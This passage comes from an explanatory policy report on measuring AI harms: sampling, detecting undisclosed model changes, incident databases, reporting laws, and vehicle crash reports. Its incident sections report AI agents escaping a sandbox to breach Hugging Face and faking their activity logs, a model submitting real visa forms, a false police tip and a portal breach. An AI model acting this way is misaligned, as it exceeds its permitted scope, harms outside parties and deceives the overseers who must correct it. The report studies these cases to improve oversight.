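A better design would have people check random samples of flagged and unflagged images without knowing which is which. At least two people should judge each image, since a classifier can't be more reliable than the human labels used to test it. The researchers can then publish the measured sensitivity and specificity, along with the uncertainty in both. One person can check a thousand images in a day or two, which is little work compared with what these groups had already done.

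### Comparing before and after

X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users around 9 January and announced further limits on 14 January. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in the first sample to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

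It gives no sample size for the second measurement. This hardly affects the broad conclusion, because even 100 randomly chosen images would be enough to tell 50 per cent from 10 per cent. But anyone who wanted to know whether the new figure was 9 per cent or 4 per cent would need the sample size.

The change in users is a bigger problem. Verified accounts made 22 per cent of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 per cent of verified users' images and 60 per cent of other users' images showed minimal attire in December. The overall share would have been 51 per cent. Shutting out unverified users would have cut it to 20 per cent without any change in what Grok would generate, and only the remaining fall to 10 per cent would be due to new filters. AI Forensics could have tested this explanation by publishing the share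 for verified users in both periods.

The harmful share of a service's output can also fall while the number of harmful images rises. If a service doubled its output while the harmful share dropped from 10 to 6 per cent, more people would be harmed than before. Here both the share and the number probably fell, since the Times reports that the first restriction greatly reduced the number of images.

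These measurements cover only Grok's public account on X. AI Forensics looked at 2,000 conversations from Grok's separate app and website and found mostly nudity or sexual activity, far more explicit than the images on X. Some of the activity may have moved there from X, which the public sample could not have shown.

### When a test finds no failures

A tester who sends a chatbot 10,000 independent prompts and gets no dangerous answer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, but not that it is zero. This follows from the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of very nearly 3/n after n independent tests with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives the bound.

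For a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, a rate just under that bound would mean nearly 30,000 dangerous answers daily. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need to run 3 million tests without getting a dangerous answer, and the service could still produce up to 100 of them a day.

The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and someone would recognise a failure. Prompts that the tester made up are a poor match for real use. They may well contain more dangerous requests than ordinary traffic, which would make the result reassuring, or they may lack the odd phrasing and long conversations in which real failures occur.

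Testers can get a much tighter bound by concentrating tests where failures are likely. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 touches on suicide, and the tester is looking for dangerous answers in those. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about one. If the tester instead runs 10,000 realistic conversations about suicide and sees no failures, the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to that group alone. A service of this size has 10,000 such conversations a day, so the bound is about 3 failures a day instead of 30,000. But the tester needs to know how common such conversations are to calculate this, and usually only the company has that figure.

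The rule of three also applies to hand checks of a classifier. If reviewers had checked 1,000 of the 19,899 images that the CCDH's process did not class as sexualised images of children, and found no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. That would mean up to 60 missed images among the 19,899. The total for X could then be 37,000 instead of 23,000, well above the top of the sampling interval.

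### Noticing that the model has changed

Each of these measurements describes a system at a single point in time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once the conditions behind them no longer hold, which requires somebody to notice when those conditions change.

Companies do not always announce changes to a deployed model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares the terms of six providers of language models and finds no contract that promises to keep a model stable or to give notice of changes. Four of the six use general model names that they redirect to newer models over time. Four also offer fixed versions, but the way a company runs a fixed version can still change. According to OpenAI's documentation, this may alter the output a few times a year. Sometimes the company itself does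 not notice a change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

The obvious way to catch a change is to send the same prompts at intervals and compare scores. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, and the tester wants to know if this falls to 87 per cent. A test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of comparisons where nothing has changed. To have an 80 per cent chance of catching the real fall, the number of prompts in each round must be about:

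(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / (0.90 − 0.87)² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Because the formula squares the size of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

This formula treats the two rounds as unrelated samples. A tester who reuses the same questions and compares the answers one by one needs fewer questions. For example, if 4 per cent of answers turn from right to wrong and 1 per cent from wrong to right, about 430 questions are enough. The reduction is smaller when answers vary from one run to the next without any change in the model, as they often do.

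Daily testing also produces frequent false alarms. At the 5 per cent level, a year of daily tests on a model that never changes gives about 18 (365 × 0.05). A company could fairly dismiss a critic who raised a false alarm every three weeks. The tester can demand much stronger evidence each day, but to hold false alarms to about one in 20 years of daily testing and still catch the same fall, each round would need around 4,900 prompts.

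Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a more economical approach that accumulates evidence over successive rounds. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 very short requests every few hours, compares the spread of answers with a baseline, and declares a change only when the accumulated evidence passes a preset threshold. In trials on models the team controlled, it caught swaps of model, version and serving software at the next round, but took 18 rounds to detect a slight change to the setting that controls randomness.

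### What the published tests found

A score on a set of questions can stay the same while the answers change, so researchers have built tests that compare the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to know whether companies that host Meta's openly released Llama models were really serving the models that Meta published. Their method is a two-sample test:

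1. Send the same 20 to 25 prompts to the hosted model and to a reference copy, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each.
2. Measure how similar the answers are, position by position, within each set and between the two sets.
3. Work out how large a difference chance alone would produce, for instance by comparing the reference copy with itself many times.
4. Report a change if answers from different sets are less alike than chance can explain.

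In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times out of four. The alterations included quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (points of access to a hosted model) at nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from Meta's originals. They had set the false alarm rate at 1 per cent per endpoint, so they would expect less than one false alarm across all 31. Each audit cost under a dollar. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

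A difference in output does not necessarily mean worse performance, however. On programming tasks, larger differences in text were only moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and the code and a large set of answers are public, so others can repeat the work.

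The test needs a reference copy to establish whether a host has altered a model. Outsiders have no such copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, so they can only compare its current answers with earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to do this. At the lowest randomness setting, a model should give the same first word every time. But for certain short inputs, two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely, and the answer flips between them. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. The tester searches for such inputs, records both answers and later checks that both still appear.

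If a model is equally likely to answer an input with either of two words, three repeats of that input will give the same word each time in a quarter of cases by chance (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). With five such inputs, all five will do so only about once in 1,000 rounds. Chauvin and colleagues used five where they could find them, and counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they monitored 53 endpoints and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, the replacement of a Mistral model by an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year. The study left out expensive models, so its count is weak evidence of how often the leading ones change. In a later, larger set, the search for suitable inputs failed on about a fifth of the endpoints. Where a company reveals the probabilities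 behind each word, Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports that an earlier method costs less, at 14 cents a year for hourly checks of GPT-4.1.

At these prices a small charity could monitor every major model, so cost is no longer a good reason not to. Interpreting the alarms is harder. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Another host, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm in nearly every round in November, while the model's own developer triggered none. A change of hardware may have no effect on the medical advice a model gives. An alarm is best treated as a reason to rerun the slower test for the harm in question, and the tester can use the alarm's date to identify which earlier results to doubt.

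A company that wanted to cheat could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) proposes publishing some of the prompts, so that others can repeat the check, while keeping the rest secret and replacing them regularly. Secret prompts do not help if the company singles out the auditor's account from the start, because it could then pass every later comparison. Registered testers under a safe harbour face the same problem. *FARE* (2026), which describes a test for undeclared changes in image generators, assumes that the company answers honestly while the auditor collects the baseline. Testers can make singling out an account harder by sending some prompts from ordinary accounts.

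## Collecting reports of incidents and near misses

A sample of outputs shows what a system produced, but seldom what happened as a result. Researchers could count the images Grok posted, but a test account would not reveal that an AI scribe's note had led a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. Outsiders learn of such cases only if somebody notices and reports them to a journalist, a public database or an authority.

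Definitions partly determine what people report. An incident is usually an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both and note that by July 2025 the field had no agreed definition.

### Three public collections

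Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, justifies it by comparison with aviation, which became safe partly because the industry analysed and archived its accidents. He argues that AI companies have no such collective memory and so repeat each other's mistakes. There are two similar collections, one run by the OECD and the other called the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how the three find and define cases.

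| Collection | How it finds cases | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, with a leaderboard to encourage them | Alleged harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system |
| OECD monitor | Scanning of reputable news media | Events in which AI led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
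| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions | Sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm |

The AI Incident Database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025, and the OECD monitor holds several times as many. These totals are a poor measure of harm because there is no agreed rule for when repeated failures count as one incident. One entry in the OECD monitor covers about 3 million Grok images. A database with one entry per victim would be far larger without recording any more harm. AI writes both the monitor's summaries and its reasons for calling an event an incident, so errors like the one about consent in the Grok entry can affect both.

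All three collections depend heavily on the press. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that incident databases draw mainly on news and other public reports. A case therefore tends to reach them only if a journalist hears of it and thinks it worth a story. The press will probably report a famous chatbot doing something bizarre, but may never report a scribe that gets one dose in 1,000 wrong. The number of entries can also rise just because editors have become more interested in AI.

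### Estimating what the lists miss

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works with two lists of incidents. Suppose list A has 400 cases, list B has 300, and 120 cases are on both. List A then contains 40 per cent of B's cases (120 out of 300). If A is equally likely to pick up any case, it should also contain about 40 per cent of all cases, which gives:

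total ≈ 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

The two lists together hold 580 different cases (400 + 300 − 120), so about 420 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. The 95 per cent interval for that total is roughly 880 to 1,110, allowing only for chance.

The calculation assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Databases that draw on the same newspapers violate this assumption. Suppose the true total is 2,000 and only half of those cases reach the press. Among the 1,000 that do, A lists 400 and B independently lists 300, so they share about 120 (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.3). The formula again gives 1,000, which is only the number of cases in the press. The other 1,000 could not appear on either list, so the overlap does not reflect them.

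Some errors instead make the estimate too high. If the people comparing the lists miss 20 of the shared cases, perhaps because the entries have different titles, the overlap falls to 100 and the estimate rises to 1,200. The estimate is also too high when the lists cover different countries, because they then share too few cases.

Comparing the databases with a list that does not come from the news would give a much better estimate. If 100 complaints to a regulator were a random draw from the 2,000 cases, about 29 of them would be among the 580 already in the databases, and 580 × 100 / 29 gives the correct total of 2,000. Real complaints are never quite random, but they would include cases that no journalist covered. Compulsory reports from companies could also include such cases if the legal definitions were broad enough.

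### What companies must report

Carmakers and medical device makers must already report some AI failures. The main reporting duties for other AI systems come from the EU's AI Act and laws in a few US states.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
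| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | Applies |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as in California | DIGIT, a new state office | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

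The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses do not count.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed most of the rules for these. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses such as hiring, to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 73 probably applies to few systems. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay mainly gave Brussels more time. The delay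 did not extend to general-purpose models, for which the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

SB 53 has a narrower trigger. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
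3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, but the state must review only those from developers. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year.

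New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition with a 72-hour deadline, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Fischer and Presta add that no incident so far in which AI agents broke out of their test environments has clearly met the definition. If they are right, California's first summary could be almost empty.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. Agents built on the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face and took the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 700 agents joined the attack. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion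 on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined that clause in July. They thought the agents had arguably used deception, although it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They also thought the breach arguably fell outside the exception for tests, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. They considered the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet.

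In August, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthened the first point. The last condition is still open to argument. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions both cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both, on a much smaller scale. California's reading is defensible, but a company that wanted to report could have argued the other way. Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism is more persuasive. A company may need a full investigation to know whether a model deceived it or whether the risk has grown, but a report is meant to give the authorities a reason to ask for that investigation.

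OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. It is unclear whether it had to, because the breach fits none of the Act's four kinds of harm well. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding. The AI Office nonetheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU has therefore got further than California, although its definition of a serious incident may not cover the breach either. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

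### The visa forms and the federal response

The second case did much less damage. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed one application in May and nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered.

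Anthropic told the government and described this type of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. The visa forms clearly fall outside SB 53's definition of an incident, because there was no injury, no theft of weights and no sign that the model had deceived Anthropic. They do not fit the EU's definition either.

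*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a federal reporting process began to develop within days. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. The next day, three federal agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

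Those agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, compromising the measures its operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies treat prompt injection attacks, in which an outsider plants instructions for the agent, as ordinary cybersecurity incidents. They put control near misses in a separate category.

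Hoefer thinks the visa forms look much like a control incident. That is probably right, but it depends on what controls Anthropic had set up. If a rule or technical barrier restricted the model to the practice site, the model got past it. If the only limit was an assumption that the practice form would load, there was hardly a control to compromise.

| Definition | Breach of Hugging Face | Visa forms |
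|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: harm or near harm | Yes | Arguably, as near harm |
| OECD: harm | Probably | Probably not |
| EU: serious incident | Disputed | Almost certainly not |
| California, New York and Illinois: critical safety incident | No, according to California | No |
| US agencies: control incident | Yes | Probably |

The US agencies' definition is the only official one in the table likely to cover both cases, and their guidance is voluntary. The task force said companies "must" report such breakouts, but Fischer and Presta could find no federal law that clearly requires it.

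### Deadlines that run from discovery

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company can meet it long after the incident happened. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. That was fairly prompt counting from discovery, but the police complained of a delay of about two months.

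Months can pass before a developer discovers an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in from January 2026 that the company found only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had left out the set of transcripts that recorded the break-in. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

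Few companies would search on that scale without being asked, and a deadline that starts at discovery gives them no reason to. Regulators could require a minimum amount of searching and ask for the date of discovery as well as the date of the incident. With both dates, they could compare how long each company takes to notice its own failures. California's form requires only the date of the incident.

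Companies that discover an incident may still be slow to warn those affected. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the warning to a general public inbox.

### Three incident forms

The European Commission has published draft templates for incident reports, the OECD has a framework of 29 criteria, and CSET has proposed what a compulsory report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues compare all three.

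| Subject | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | How and where people were using it, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted | Technical documents, such as model cards and datasheets |
| The cause | What went wrong and the likely cause; the root cause can wait for the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the outset |
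| The harm | Type and severity | Type and severity | Type and severity, plus how often it occurs, whether anyone can remedy it and whether people could opt out |
| Those affected | Mainly users | Many groups, such as children, businesses and trade unions | Affected organisations and individuals |

Suppose an AI scribe writes the wrong drug into a patient's notes. The Commission's version number would help identify other hospitals using software with the same fault, which neither a model card nor a description of the clinic would do. But the doctor is the scribe's user, so a form that concentrates on users could leave out the patient who took the drug. The OECD's form is better at recording who was hurt and whether the doctor relied too much on the software.

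For a report due within days, the Commission's approach to causes is the most realistic. A provider with two days to report a power failure will rarely know the root cause, and a long list of categories would encourage guessing. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions can produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. They also note that the Commission does not define the "end date" of an incident, which could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

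California asks for less information than any of the three forms. A developer may amend its report later but does not have to, so the state may never receive more than the first few lines. Arnold and Llerena's questions about Hugging Face included how secure the sandbox was, what incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. None of these questions is on California's form. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

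### Near misses and the burden of reporting them

Serious harm is usually too rare to show a trend. If a company has four harmful incidents one year and two the next, the drop could easily be luck. But if there are 200 near misses for each harmful incident, a fall from 800 to 400 almost certainly reflects a real change. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. CSET wants near-miss reporting to be compulsory.

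Near misses are a useful guide to accidents only if the two have similar causes. A company could halve its near misses by fixing a common but harmless fault and be no safer. Reports collected over several years could show which kinds of event go on to cause harm and which only look alarming.

Critics object that compulsory reports on near misses would overwhelm both companies and authorities. The workload depends on how broadly a near miss is defined. If a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and one in a million contains a near miss, that makes 36,500 reports a year. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 11 full-time staff. If a looser definition covered one conversation in 10,000, the same work would take about 1,100. In Anthropic's large search, for example, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and after an AI model had reviewed them all, the search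 had found only the four serious cases that Anthropic already knew about.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could reduce the reporting load by submitting less urgent events at regular intervals, anonymised and combined, and by sending only a brief notice during an emergency. Listing specific events to report would also help. "A model reached the internet from a sandbox" is much easier to apply than "an event that could have caused harm", and it would have covered the Hugging Face breach whether or not anyone was hurt.

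Getting candid reports is harder. A useful report explains what failed and what the engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove the same things. US aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

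GovAI, an AI governance think tank, includes a similar protection among seven recommendations. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, advises lawmakers to:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
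4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these respond directly to the Hugging Face breach. With better tracing, Hugging Face could have learned whose agents were attacking it. An independent investigation could have gone further than METR's, which OpenAI limited to 18 days of activity although the company had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

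California's law already covers internal use in principle, so the second recommendation would achieve little there unless the state also lowered its threshold. The sixth recommendation could conflict with the third and seventh if a company used a safe harbour to escape the consequences of what investigators found. Protecting only the report would avoid most of this conflict, because a prosecutor could not use the report against the company but could still gather other evidence, and victims could still sue.

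### Incidents outside the frontier companies

GovAI's proposals would mostly produce more information about a few large companies. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and only encourages reports about smaller ones. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argues that computing power is the wrong criterion for AI agents. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

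Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The demonstration does not show how likely such an attack is. If somebody released such a worm, the model's developer might have nothing to report, because it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the organisations that deploy AI.

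They also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose shared infrastructure to make reports easier to file, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. The faked logs in the Hugging Face case give some support to their warning that models can learn to mislead investigators. This risk is a good reason to keep logs where agents cannot alter them, and the federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs.

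A wider duty to report would cover many small organisations without safety staff, so the objection about burden is stronger for them. It would be reasonable to ask a clinic for the product's name and version, the date, and what happened to the patient, and to ask the developer for the technical details. Even a report that short would record harm that the developer cannot see.

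## Road vehicles and medical devices: what compulsory event reports have shown

US law already requires the makers of two kinds of AI product to report harmful events on a standard form. Companies that make or run automated vehicles report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Makers of medical devices report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The crash reports have led to investigations and recalls, and outsiders have used them to estimate how safe Waymo's driverless cars are. Researchers have learned much less about medical AI from the device reports, although the FDA's reporting system is decades older.

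### What the crash order requires

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order binds the companies it names, including carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators, and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving under certain conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. A crash counts if either kind of system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software handed control back at the last moment.

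The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and sets these duties:

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report | 5 days after notice |
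| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Report | No report | 5 days after notice |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the following month |

"Notice" includes data from the vehicle, a customer's complaint or a news story, even if nobody at the company has verified it. The company therefore has to report before it investigates. By contrast, a frontier developer in California may need a full investigation before it knows whether it has anything to report. A carmaker that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

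Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update after ten days, according to the law firm Buchalter (2023). The amendment also ended duplicate reports from several companies on the same crash, and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. Companies no longer have to report minor collisions in which another vehicle hits an automated one, which is a small loss. They also no longer have to report Level 2 crashes that require a tow truck but involve no airbag deployment or hospital visit. This loss matters more, because information on Level 2 systems was already poor. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, welcomed the order's survival but objected that it now leaves out some crashes and does little about companies that under-report.

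NHTSA publishes the reports every month as downloadable spreadsheets. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are among the most useful fields for an outside analyst. The order runs until April 2028, and in May 2026 the agency applied to keep collecting the reports for another three years (NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives the terms).

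### From crash reports to recalls

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas because of four crash reports. In each crash, a car using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system, had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare or fog reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are far too few to estimate a crash rate, but an investigator looking for a defect mainly needs a plausible common cause.

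Reports of minor crashes can be useful too. In May 2024 the agency began investigating Waymo after its cars hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and a year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars. The amended order still covers such collisions, however slight the damage, because the automated car strikes the object or vehicle.

The order does not cover events without a crash. In 2025 a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of it from a media report with video and opened an investigation, and Waymo recalled its software in December. On a public street, bystanders with cameras can partly make up for the lack of near-miss reports.

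The best-known false report came from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and two months later it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

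Those sums were trivial for General Motors, and the loss of the permits did far more damage. The omission came to light because the car had filmed the event and regulators eventually saw the footage. NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it ran and how far they drove, which the order does not require.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The rules had required most of these reports within one or five days of the company receiving notice of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. This doesn't obviously excuse the delay, since data from a vehicle counts as notice whether or not an employee has read it. The public files give the month of each crash and of each report, so outsiders can look for long delays themselves.

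### Why crash counts need miles

When NHTSA published its first Level 2 figures in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes. This is weak evidence that Tesla's system was worse than its rivals', because Tesla had many cars on the road and they automatically send crash data to the company. According to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer without such data may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains, and companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel.

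Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) show in *Rise of the machines* that crash counts can mislead if mileage is ignored. The researchers, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, counted 16 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in 2023 that were serious enough for a police report, and 47 in 2024. But Waymo's driverless mileage more than quadrupled, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. With only 16 crashes in the first year, that fall could be chance, but there is no sign of the deterioration that the raw counts suggest.

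To reach those counts, the researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded events off public roads, events with a human driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car, which left 736. Because human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, the researchers read the written accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736, or 22 per cent.

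Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of those 159 crashes, over about 50 million miles of driving. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95 per cent interval: 60 to 75). Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

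The same records contain 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars, but nobody can turn these into a comparable rate because Cruise didn't publish the necessary mileage. The rate would match Waymo's if the cars had driven 32 million miles, but would be about the same as the average human driver's in the study if they had driven 10 million.

### Waymo's comparison and who has checked it

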